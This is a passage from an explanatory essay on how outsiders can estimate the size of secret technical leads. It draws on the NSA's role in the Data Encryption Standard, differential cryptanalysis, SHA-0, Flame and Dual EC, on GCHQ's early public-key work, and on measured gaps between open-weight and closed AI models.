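# Inferring the size of secret technical leads from indirect public signals

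## What a secret technical lead is and how its size can be stated

A secret technical lead is the gap between what a secret holder knows or can do and what the open world knows or can do at the same date. Governments have held such leads in code-breaking, aircraft design and nuclear physics. Companies hold them whenever something works in the laboratory before anyone outside has heard of it. An outsider is anyone without access to the secret, whether a scholar, a journalist, a rival firm or a foreign government. Outsiders have to rely on visible evidence such as products, budgets, hiring, sightings, leaks and official remarks.

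Much of the known history concerns two government agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects those of the US government. It was founded in 1952, though the cr.yp.to blog (2022) traces its predecessors back to a code-breaking office that lost its funding in 1929. The newest cases concern frontier AI laboratories, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Their staff can use internal models that the public cannot.

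### Thirty years or three

In one online exchange about whether secrecy helps a country stay ahead, a commentator put the NSA roughly 30 years ahead of published cryptography, citing past leaks and the times when academics had caught up. A second commentator offered to bet at 15 to 1 against that figure. A third called 30 years impossible but thought a broad lead of 3 years might be plausible, with perhaps 10 in a narrow area that few academics work on. A fourth, more sympathetic to the idea of a large gap in code-breaking, guessed 2 years for hacking.

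People with better access have given figures nearer the low end. At a conference panel in March 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said the agency was ahead by "a small handful of years, on average", according to MCPmag's *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (2010). He explained that the agency reads academic research but does not publish its own. IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief* reported that he also conceded the agency had been losing ground for 20 years. Snow was speaking for himself, and a retired official has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate a former employer's abilities, so his figure is only indirect evidence of the lead's size.

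Two years earlier, the cryptographer Matt Blaze had found the public evidence mixed. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Blaze, 2008), he cited both the NSA's impressive cipher designs and its blunders, such as early problems with a standard called SHA. He suspected that the agency had a large lead in interception technology, for example in making sense of unknown radio signals, where few civilians do research. In cryptography itself, he thought the open community had probably become a serious competitor.

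So the estimates run from 2 or 3 years to 30, for what looks like one quantity. It is not one quantity.

### Time and performance

A *calendar lead* is the time the open world will need to reach the secret holder's present position. A *capability gap* is the difference in performance between the two at one date, on some scale. The same lead can look large on one measure and small on the other.

Published AI models are a convenient example because anyone can score both sides. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it compared the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. The open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or by four months when measured in time. The same lead can sound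 like a full product generation or a short wait, depending on the unit.

Converting a lead from points to months requires a rate of progress, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step before answering. An 8-point lead equals about seven months at the first rate and sixteen at the second. Epoch AI's direct measurement was four months, shorter than both, which suggests that the leaders had lately been improving faster than their long-run trend, or in jumps that a trend line smooths over.

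Lags measured this way describe the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is a model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached the same score. By that formula, the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a different index, was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then scored 60. D − T shows how long the open developers would take to cover those nine points only if they go on to move as fast as the leaders did.

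In a slow field, by contrast, a lead stated in years exaggerates the difference in skill. In *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, Pickens summarizes Snow as saying that the gap was huge in the 1980s, but that by 2010 the two sides were "very close together" and the field was mature and slow-moving. Snow still put them a handful of years apart. Both descriptions can be true because a small difference in skill takes years to close when open research advances slowly.

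Both measures also depend on the field and the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by four months overall in May 2026, but by six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to fourteen months over that period, so someone could make it look small or large by choosing which month to cite.

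### Knowing a thing and having it work

A secret technical lead can be a *knowledge lead* (knowing an idea that others lack), a *working lead* (having a system built on the idea that works and is in use), or both.

A secret lead in knowledge may bring little practical advantage, as the security writer Bruce Schneier argued about the NSA. In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis—And Can We Resist It?*, Schneier (2013) thought it very probable that the agency had techniques against ciphers that academics had not found. Trying every possible key was practical at the time for keys of somewhat under 80 bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. Modern ciphers use at least 128 bits, so a secret shortcut would have to save at least 48 bits' worth of work before it could read anyone's messages. It would also have to work from very little known text, such as the standard opening of a Word document,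 whereas the best published attack on an older cipher needed 70 terabytes. Schneier judged a practical break of this kind "so impossible as to be fanciful".

Techdirt's *If The NSA's Not Complaining About Encryption* covered the opposite situation in 2015, a lead that came from money rather than secret knowledge. Many systems relied on the same few large prime numbers for Diffie-Hellman, a common method by which two computers agree on a secret key. For the most common key strength, a special-purpose machine costing a few hundred million dollars could crack about one such prime a year. The mathematics was public, but almost no one had the money to use it this way. An agency that did could read traffic that others could not. Techdirt inferred from leaked budget papers that the NSA had probably done this, but the papers did not prove that the machine existed.

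People inside the NSA drew the same distinction. *Third Party Nations*, a 1989 article from the agency's internal journal that the NSA released in 2007, presents a debate between a "Conservative" and a "Liberal" about sharing techniques with foreign partners. The Conservative holds that the United States still has "a substantial lead" in cryptology, and that the gap between publicly available technology and its actual use is ordinarily very wide. The Liberal replies that advanced methods are already spreading through the open literature. These are debating positions and do not establish the agency's view. But as Blaze noticed, even the Conservative's argument for caution relied more on other people's slow deployment than on better mathematics.

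Much of the disagreement over whether the lead was 30 years or 3 arose because the two sides were measuring different things. The higher figure was based on cases where academics caught up, so it described particular ideas, mostly from decades ago, and knowledge of them more than use. The sceptics were judging the agency's general competence in the present. The record does support a long lead on a single idea. Schneier dates the NSA's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, the attack that the Data Encryption Standard turned out to resist, to the 1970s, and academics' knowledge of it to the early 1990s. That is a lead of between one and two decades in what is usually the main example. Thirty years fits none of the measures, while 3 is close to Snow's average for 2010 but would be far too low as an upper limit for any one technique.

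### Three questions an outsider can ask

Whether a secret programme exists, what it is about, and how far ahead it is are separate questions. People tend to confuse them, but evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding a particular thing, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to withhold. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. For example, it is public knowledge that the NSA breaks codes. Which codes it can break is a shallow secret, and a method that no outsider has imagined is a deep one. Outsiders can at least decide to investigate a shallow secret, because they know it exists.

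Outsiders can typically tell that secret work is going on but not what it is for. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Leichter (2008) recalled that a mathematician he knew left a university for the NSA in about 1975. The man specialized in algebraic geometry, then one of the purest fields of mathematics, and for years nobody outside could guess what a code-breaking agency would want with it. (The field includes the study of elliptic curves, on which cryptographers later built widely used systems.) The story is an anecdote told three decades later, but it fits the general pattern. Richards Heuer, who wrote on method for CIA analysts, compared such evidence to a fever in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A high temperature helps a doctor see that a patient is sick but helps very little in telling which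 illness it is.

Size is harder still to state, partly because the possible answers form a continuum. When the US Director of National Intelligence referred in 2013 to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", a journalist asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson what this might mean. In *NSA*, Aaronson gave about a 99% probability to flaws in how people implement encryption and about 1% to a big advance in the underlying mathematics. Leaked documents published days later suggested a still more mundane explanation, that the NSA was pressing companies and standards bodies to leave it a way in. Within the week, Aaronson revised his framing. He wrote that there was an "enormous continuum" between a full break of modern encryption and no new ideas at all, and that the agency might be at many points along it. For instance, it might be able to crack ten strong keys a year at great expense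 and still want every back door it could get.

The same visible facts also tend to be consistent with leads of very different sizes. Schneier cites leaked figures of 35,000 people and $11 billion a year for the US military's code-making and code-breaking programme, with $440 million of that for research. Spending on this scale makes it almost certain that a programme exists, but it is about as likely with a two-year lead as with a ten-year lead.

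A lead measured in calendar time also depends on how fast outsiders will work in the future, so even the director of a secret laboratory cannot know how long they will take to catch up. Open cryptography may be speeding up now. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green on AI as a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability". If Green is right, an NSA lead that would have lasted ten years at the old pace could be much shorter, even if the NSA loses none of its own capability.

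### Signals, base rates and likelihood ratios

A *signal* is something an outsider can observe that is more or less likely if the lead exists than if it does not. Its *likelihood ratio* is the probability of observing it if the lead exists, divided by the probability of observing it if the lead does not exist. The *base rate* is how often such leads have occurred in comparable cases, or how large they have been, before one considers any signal.

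Alan Turing showed his fellow code-breakers how these fit together in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a Second World War paper that remained classified for decades (the date is that of the typeset edition). He asks whether a man who died in his bed died of heart failure. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those die in bed, and that a quarter of all other men die in bed. Turing said his facts were probably "hopelessly inaccurate". Out of 60 deaths, heart failure causes 12, of which 8 happen in bed, and other causes account for 48, of which 12 happen in bed. Heart failure therefore causes 8 of the 20 deaths in bed, or 40%.

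The likelihood ratio is two thirds divided by one quarter, or about 2.7, so the bed is evidence for heart failure and doubles its probability from 20% to 40%. Heart failure is still the less likely explanation because it was uncommon to begin with. Outsiders who find a suspicious fact about a secret laboratory often consider only the likelihood ratio and ignore how probable their explanation was before they found it.

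On the 2010 panel, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, said he had looked through hundreds of titles of declassified articles from NSA journals and found none on public-key cryptography, the family of methods that includes RSA. He took this as proof that the agency had been far behind. According to MCPmag, Snow answered that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same terms. The missing titles are strong evidence if the agency would have used Shamir's vocabulary. But if it used its own terms, he would have found no such titles whether or not it had done the work, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

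Base rates for secret leads are less reliable than those for causes of death. They come only from secrets that were later revealed, and there is no reason to think those are typical. People also disagree about how a lead usually changes over time. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* reviews a 1989 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secret programmes gain at first and then decay, as they lose outside criticism and settle technical disputes by politics. A reader replied that bodies such as the NSA had worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline. Snow's account of a shrinking gap is consistent with Kantrowitz's argument, but it is equally consistent with an agency that stayed as good as ever while open research improved.

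### What counts as detecting a lead

Almost any secret looks guessable in hindsight, so it helps to set a standard in advance. An outsider has *detected* a lead if, before disclosure, they said on record that the holder was ahead in a named field, and based that claim on signals that would have been less likely without the lead. In the 1970s, colleagues told Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of Diffie-Hellman, that he was wasting his time, since the NSA had a huge budget and must already have found anything he could find. This does not count as detection, because someone who assumes it about every idea will be right whenever a secret comes out, regardless of the signals.

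Outsiders have *missed* a lead if it existed and they either judged that there was none or never raised the possibility. A lead counts as missed even if no public signal could have alerted them, though the cause is then inadequate evidence rather than faulty reasoning. A *false alarm* is the opposite error of announcing a lead that did not exist.

The size of a lead needs a separate test, because someone can detect a lead and still misjudge its size by a decade. An estimate of size is correct if the true figure falls within the stated range for the stated field, date and measure. The range must also be narrow enough to rule out something that informed people believed. "Between 0 and 30 years" would have been a safe estimate of the NSA's lead at almost any time since 1952, but too wide to be useful.

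## Reading a published product for the knowledge behind it: the Data Encryption Standard

An organization can keep a method secret and still have to publish a product designed with it. The best-documented example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. Its full specification was public from March 1975, but the reasons for its most important numbers stayed secret until the early 1990s. Until then, outsiders tried to work out what the designers knew from the numbers alone.

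### Block ciphers and S-boxes

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a message in blocks of fixed size, and the same key reverses the scrambling. DES uses 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and then runs 16 rounds. In each round, a scrambling function takes the right half and 48 bits drawn from the key, and DES combines the function's output with the left half using XOR. The halves then change places. XOR, written ⊕, gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

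The function contains eight lookup tables called S-boxes (S for substitution). Each takes six bits and outputs four. Everything else in DES copies bits, moves them around or XORs them, and an attacker could write all of that as simple linear equations. Don Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they are the only nonlinear part of DES, and that the cipher would be trivial to break if they were linear too.

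The strength of DES depends on eight tables of 64 small numbers. The first row of the first table begins 14, 4, 13, 1. The published standard gave no reason for choosing those numbers over others.

### Following a difference instead of a message

An attacker can't trace a single message through DES because unknown key bits enter before every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead encrypts two messages under the same key and tracks only the difference between them. If X and X* are the two inputs and K is the key, the key cancels out because (X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*. The attacker can also predict exactly how copying and moving bits changes the difference, so only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty.

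That uncertainty is uneven, and the attack exploits this. The Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, counted how often each input difference leads to each output difference in every S-box. For any input difference there are 64 ordered pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so a perfectly even box would assign four pairs to each output difference. The first S-box is far from even. An input difference of 34 in hexadecimal (base 16) can produce only eight output differences. Sixteen of the 64 pairs give an output difference of 2, only two give 4, and none gives 0.

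Their worked example shows how such a table exposes a key. Suppose the attacker knows that the two inputs are 01 and 35 before the key enters, and that the two outputs differ by D. The inputs differ by 34 whatever the key is. Only eight of the 64 possible inputs to this S-box belong to a pair that differs by 34 and gives outputs differing by D: 06, 10, 16, 1C, 22, 24, 28 and 32. The key must have turned 01 into one of these eight, so XORing 01 with each gives eight candidates for the six key bits. A second pair of inputs, with a different output difference, gives six candidates.

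| Inputs before the key enters | Output difference | Candidate keys |
|---|---|---|
| 01 and 35 | D | 07, 11, **17**, 1D, **23**, 25, 29, 33 |
| 21 and 15 | 3 | 00, 14, **17**, 20, **23**, 34 |

Only 17 and 23 appear in both rows. Separating them requires a pair with a different input difference, because 17 and 23 themselves differ by 34. Two pairs have cut 64 possibilities to two, and the same procedure works on the other seven boxes.

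### From one box to sixteen rounds

In the full cipher, the attacker sees only the input to the first round and the output of the last. To use the table on the last round, they need to know the difference entering that round, which they can predict only with some probability. They therefore choose a starting difference that has an unusually likely path through the rounds, and have the target machine encrypt a very large number of pairs with that difference. For each pair, they tally the last-round keys that are consistent with the expected path. Pairs that followed the path always add to the right key's count. The other pairs add to the counts more or less at random, so with enough pairs the right key has the highest count.

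In the best path that Biham and Shamir found, a difference between two messages enters three neighbouring S-boxes and disappears because both messages give the same outputs. The chances for the three boxes are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. In the next round, the function receives two identical inputs, so the pattern continues with certainty, and it then repeats every two rounds. Biham and Shamir found ways around four of the 16 rounds, which leaves twelve, so the difference must disappear six times. The chance of that is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

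This is roughly the number of messages the attack needs. The attack breaks a six-round version of DES in under 0.3 seconds on a personal computer of the time, using 240 encrypted messages. Eight rounds take less than two minutes and about 16,000 messages. The full 16 rounds need 2⁴⁷ messages of the attacker's choosing, and the analysis then takes about 2³⁷ steps. Trying keys one by one takes about 2⁵⁵ attempts, so in theory the differential attack takes some 250 times less work.

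Coppersmith made a good objection to that comparison. An attacker can try keys on their own computers, but the differential attack needs the victim's machine to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text that the attacker has chosen, which nobody could arrange in practice. The most powerful method in the open literature therefore barely improved on brute force, and the designers had made sure of that 16 years earlier.

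### IBM, the standards bureau and the NSA

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between cash machines and the bank's computer. IBM developed several ciphers, including one called Lucifer. According to a 1987 account by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the NSA reviewed IBM's ciphers during patenting to decide whether to classify them, and chose not to.

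Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted a public cipher for government use but had almost no expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective written about 25 years later, records that a first call in May 1973 produced nothing suitable and that IBM answered a second call in August 1974. The bureau published IBM's design for comment in March 1975.

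The NSA influenced the key length and the S-boxes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Official accounts conflict on the S-boxes. The committee concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with their structure and had not tampered with the design. Walter Tuchman, who led the design at IBM, insisted in 1976 that the published algorithm was exactly what IBM had submitted. But in *NSA's Role in the Development of DES* (2011), Richard "Dickie" George, then technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, describes the agency and IBM working together to modify the submission. According to an internal NSA history quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, the agency also gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher.

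### What the critics saw in 1976

The bureau held a workshop on the mathematics of DES in September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records much of what the 42 participants said. It is a rare record of outsiders examining a product for knowledge that was still secret.

Sloan, of Bell Labs, noticed almost at once that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random, and Tuchman agreed. He said IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, and had then picked the good ones that needed the smallest circuits on a chip. When Scantlin, of the company Lexar, asked how IBM had chosen them, Tuchman said that IBM had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", had found this out when it sought approval to export the cipher, and had agreed to an NSA request to keep them secret. Martin Hellman of Stanford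 later asked whether all of IBM's attempted attacks were classified as well, and Tuchman said they were.

The participants drew different conclusions. Scantlin said that the more his company analysed the S-boxes, the more uneasy it became about a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only its designer could exploit. Hellman argued that the NSA had an interest in a weak standard and that the design principles had to be public. His Stanford colleague Whitfield Diffie asked how the government could have a standard with classified design principles. Sloan recommended replacing the S-boxes with random ones. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, took "sharp issue" with Sloan because he thought well-designed boxes had to be better than random ones, though the secrecy shocked him too. Most participants accepted Tuchman's explanation. The usual story, that outsiders in general believed the S-boxes were a trapdoor,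 exaggerates how common the suspicion was.

Coppersmith later noted that Hellman, Diffie and five other critics had recovered several of the actual design rules in 1976 by studying the tables. One rule was that changing one input bit always changes at least two output bits. The critics did not know of the attack that the rules were meant to stop.

The participants could not tell from the structure of the S-boxes whether it was there for protection or for a trapdoor. Both explanations predict S-boxes that are not random, an agency that wants the reasons kept quiet, and a designer who says that all is well. Each of these signals therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one for distinguishing protection from sabotage. The suspicious participants decided based on their prior opinion of the NSA, which was reasonable but had nothing to do with the S-boxes.

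Both explanations imply a secret lead, since a trapdoor that the Stanford group could not find would have required knowledge they lacked, just as a hidden defence did. The innocent alternative was that IBM had used ordinary engineering rules and the NSA had classified them out of habit. Tuchman's remark about attacks counts against this, because there is little reason to keep a list of failed attacks secret if every attack on it is already known. A careful outsider in 1976 could have concluded that the NSA and IBM probably knew a way of attacking ciphers that public researchers did not. The public evidence did not indicate what it was or how many years others would take to find it.

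### The short key

The critics were right about the key, and their complaint needed no secret knowledge. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day, at roughly $5,000 per key. The NSA estimated that the search would take "something like 91 years", as quoted on the cr.yp.to blog. Participants in a government workshop in August 1976 disagreed about the cost and the time. According to the Senate committee, most suggested a $10 million to $12 million machine that would take between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it within a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found keys in an average of four and a half days. It cost about $130,000 according to NIST, or $250,000 according to the blog.

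The agency had therefore helped to block clever attacks and leave an expensive one open. The same internal history shows its officials wondering whether a public standard could resist everything except massive brute force but still be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". The cr.yp.to blog, which strongly criticizes the NSA, interprets this as a decision to sabotage public standards. The quoted passage is worded as a question, but if the answer had been yes, we would expect a cipher like DES, hardened but with a short key. Such a cipher would have given the NSA a practical lead from its budget, in addition to the knowledge lead hidden in the S-boxes.

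### Outsiders find the attack

Researchers working in the open worked out differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990. Some of the ideas appeared in Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on FEAL, a Japanese cipher. In 1989, Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

Once outsiders had the attack, they could infer from the S-boxes what the designers had known. A report from the Crypto conference of August 1990, preserved on Tech Insider, already concluded that "the designers of DES knew about this attack", or at least about attacks of its kind. The writer gave two reasons: the attack as it then stood beat brute force against 15 rounds of DES but not against the full 16, and almost any change that Biham and Shamir made to the cipher weakened it.

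This meets the previous section's standard for detection, since nobody had yet disclosed anything, but it came after the lead had ended. The evidence had been in print since 1975, and outsiders could interpret it only after discovering for themselves the technique it was evidence of.

The argument from the number of rounds is weak because IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, also had a 16-round version, and IBM may have kept that number. The argument from altered S-boxes is much stronger. Biham and Shamir tested many variants with a simple form of their attack. Against the real DES, this form needs about 2⁵⁷ pairs of messages, so it is no better than trying every key.

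| S-boxes used in 16-round DES | Pairs of messages needed |
|---|---|
| The published ones | about 2⁵⁷ |
| Random, but with each row a permutation of 0 to 15, as in DES | 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷ in most cases |
| The published ones with a single entry changed | about 2³⁷ |
| Boxes with perfectly even difference tables | about 2³⁰ |
| Entirely random | about 2²⁰ in most cases |

Changing one of the 512 numbers in the tables can make this attack take about a million times less work. Entirely random tables, a natural reading of Sloan's proposal, would have let an attacker break the cipher with about a million pairs.

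The second row allows a rough likelihood ratio. Biham and Shamir estimated that more than 90% of ciphers with random permutations in their S-boxes could be broken with 2⁴⁷ pairs or fewer. A designer who knew to use permutations but did not know of the attack would therefore have had less than a one in ten chance of matching DES's resistance, while one who knew of the attack would almost certainly have matched it. So the resistance of the S-boxes is at least ten times more probable if the designers knew of the attack.

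Other ciphers, designed without the secret, serve as a comparison group. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version of FEAL with about 128 chosen messages, and the 16-round version of Khafre, an American cipher, in about an hour on a personal computer. Their attack beat brute force against only 11 of LOKI's 16 rounds, so an open design could resist it.

Lucifer is the most revealing comparison, because it came from the same company a few years earlier. Breaking eight rounds of Lucifer took 24 pairs of messages, whereas breaking eight rounds of DES took about 16,000 messages. The comparison is rough because the ciphers have different block sizes, but it suggests that IBM's designers learned about the attack between the two ciphers. An outsider can sometimes date a secret holder's knowledge this way if the holder has published several products.

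Outsiders still knew less than the designers for some time after the attack became public. Several researchers proposed S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables as a defence, but such boxes are far worse than the originals, as the table shows. An even difference table makes it more likely that a difference confined to a single S-box will vanish, and the DES design rules this out. IBM had spent 17 person-years analysing DES, and some of what it had learned was still ahead of the open literature in the early 1990s.

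### What Coppersmith disclosed

Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had kept quiet for 18 years. In his 1994 paper, he wrote that IBM staff had called the technique the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, they had agreed that publishing the design rules would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and would reduce the United States' advantage over other countries.

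Coppersmith also listed the rules. Under one of them, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 unordered pairs may share an output difference. The input difference 34 in the worked example is exactly at this limit, since 16 of 64 ordered pairs are eight of 32 unordered ones. Another rule minimizes the chance that a difference entering three neighbouring boxes will vanish, which is the path Biham and Shamir used. The designers got that chance down to 35/8192, or 1 in 234. A rule like that has no obvious purpose except to defeat differential cryptanalysis, so the finished tables confirm Coppersmith's account and we don't have to rely on his word alone.

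Counted from 1974, the knowledge lead over the open literature was 14 years if it ended with den Boer's partial ideas in 1988, and 16 if it ended with full publication in 1990. It may have started earlier. Tuchman told the 1976 workshop that IBM had derived its principles independently and that they had turned out to match classified ones, which implies that the NSA already had them. NSA's *Richard “Dickie” George*, a page marking his entry into the agency's Hall of Honor in 2022, credits George with creating the technique. If both accounts are right, a small industrial team with a commercial reason to look had found the method by 1974, while university researchers took until about 1990. The NSA's lead over IBM could therefore have been short despite its long lead over the journals.

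Coppersmith would not tell Biham and Shamir whether this was the strongest attack on DES his team had known of. He only repeated that he thought DES was still viable. His refusal is hard to interpret, since a person bound to secrecy might give the same answer either way.

### What the designers did not guard against

If resistance to an attack suggests that the designers knew about it, then weakness against another attack should suggest that they did not. In 1993, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui provided a test with linear cryptanalysis. His method looks for a set of input bits and a set of output bits whose XORs agree noticeably more or less often than half the time. Each such bias reveals a little about the key, and an attacker with enough messages can combine this information. By Coppersmith's figures, the attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential one. It also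 requires the attacker only to know the text, not to choose it, which makes it considerably more realistic, though still impractical.

The S-boxes had some protection, because one of IBM's rules required that no single output bit be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith pointed out that a stronger rule, covering every combination of output bits, would have helped more. As far as he recalled, IBM had not used it.

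The designers took great care over the three-box pattern, so they would probably have added the stronger rule if they had known what Matsui's attack could do. The omission is fairly good evidence that IBM did not know of linear cryptanalysis in 1974, but it is not conclusive, because meeting one rule made it harder to meet the others. The S-boxes were already as large as a single chip could hold in 1974, and Coppersmith thought larger boxes would have allowed tighter limits.

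The omission reveals less about the NSA, which may have been equally ignorant of the attack or may have known of it and chosen not to tell IBM. A product's weakness shows the limits of its designers' knowledge only if they wanted the product to be as strong as possible, and the short key is a reason to doubt that the NSA did.

A third attack gives a similar result. In *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, Biham and Biryukov extended a 1987 idea about correlations between neighbouring S-boxes to break the full cipher with about 2⁵⁰ messages, and suggested rules that would have made the S-boxes immune. Biham and Shamir had already observed that the DES boxes were only somewhat better than random in this respect. The best secret cryptanalysts of 1974, or at least those at IBM, were about 16 years ahead on one method but apparently not ahead on two others.

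### A one-bit change and a forged certificate

Two later products offer similar clues. The first is the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA designed and NIST published in 1993. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can find two messages with the same fingerprint, called a collision. In 1995, NIST replaced the algorithm with a version called SHA-1, and the original became known as SHA-0. The only difference was an extra one-bit rotation in the step that expands the message. The NSA said this corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was.

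In 1998, the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a way to find collisions in SHA-0 with about 2⁶¹ operations, against 2⁸⁰ for the generic method. The extra rotation in SHA-1 blocked their attack. If this was the flaw the NSA had found, the agency was about three years ahead. Outsiders knew much more than they had with DES, because the NSA had admitted there was a flaw and they could tell from the change where to look.

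Parts of the episode reflect badly on the agency. It had approved the faulty version only two years before withdrawing it, which is presumably why Blaze counted the early problems with SHA among its blunders. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced an actual collision in 2017. As with linear cryptanalysis, the designers either had not foreseen the later attack or had not thought it worth preventing.

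The second product is Flame, espionage software that security companies discovered on computers in the Middle East in 2012. It could pose as a Windows update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate using a collision in MD5, an older hash function. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens reconstructed the collision method from the certificate and found that it was an unpublished variant. Press reports attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, but neither government confirmed this.

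The unfamiliar method shows that Flame's makers had skilled cryptanalysts, but not that they were ahead. Stevens and two colleagues had published a method for the same kind of collision in 2007, and in 2008 they and others had used such a collision to forge a certificate. Flame's makers may have developed their variant before 2007, or may have built it afterwards from the published work. A novel technique is evidence of a lead only if public researchers could not already get the same result by other means.

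### Later judgements of the NSA's lead

The agency had a lead of 14 to 16 years on an idea from 1974, about three years on a flaw from 1995, and no demonstrable lead in Flame. These findings are consistent with what people were saying about the agency by about 2010, including Brian Snow's account of a huge gap in the 1980s that had shrunk to a handful of years. Three cases cannot establish a trend, particularly since all three became visible only because outsiders caught up with the agency or discovered its software.

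The DES story also supports Snow in his dispute with Shamir over the titles of declassified NSA papers, because insiders had their own words for differential cryptanalysis. IBM called it the "T attack", and Blaze wrote in 2008 that insiders had apparently called it the "tickle attack". Anyone searching secret titles for the public name, which Shamir had helped to coin, would have found nothing, even though the work existed.

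Blaze also cited Skipjack, an NSA cipher, as evidence of the agency's skill. It had withstood various new attacks by a margin he called narrow but apparently solid. A narrow margin may reflect precise knowledge, since a designer unsure what an attacker can do would tend to leave plenty of room, but it may also be luck. He cited weaknesses in the protocol of Clipper, the NSA's encryption chip of the 1990s, as evidence against the agency's skill.

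George was more modest than Snow. At a security conference in 2011, he said that the NSA had changed the S-boxes of DES but had added no back door. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he added, "I don't think we were good enough to sneak things in" that the audience would not have found. The altered S-boxes support his claim about DES. His remark seems less convincing as a general claim about the agency, given that the NSA had helped to standardize the random-number generator Dual EC a few years earlier.

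Dual EC contained two unexplained constants. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both of Microsoft, showed that whoever generated the constants could also have generated a secret key that made the output predictable. The following year, Shumow called exploitation "possible but improbable", partly because he thought the NSA was no longer the research powerhouse it had once been. In 2013, the *New York Times* reported that leaked NSA documents appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness.

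Both DES and Dual EC contained unexplained numbers from the same agency, and some people suspected a trapdoor in each. The suspicion was wrong for DES but apparently right for Dual EC. Those who suspected Dual EC had better evidence because they could describe exactly how the trapdoor would work, which nobody at the 1976 workshop could do for the S-boxes.

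## An idea that was never built: public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the early 1970s, three people at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography. They described it in a handful of classified papers, and the agency built no working system from them. Outsiders could study DES for clues to what its designers knew, but they had nothing comparable to study in this case. By the time GCHQ published the story in December 1997, academics had known the same methods for two decades.

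### The problem of sharing keys

A conventional cipher such as DES needs the same secret key at both ends, so someone has to deliver the key safely before the first message. Each pair of users needs its own key to keep its messages secret from other users, so a network of 1,000 users could need 499,500 keys. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) describes key management in the 1960s as very labour-intensive and recalls fears that security would suffer as networks grew.

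Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key. The receiver makes two keys, publishes one for encrypting and keeps the other secret for decrypting. The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It can be demonstrated with small numbers.

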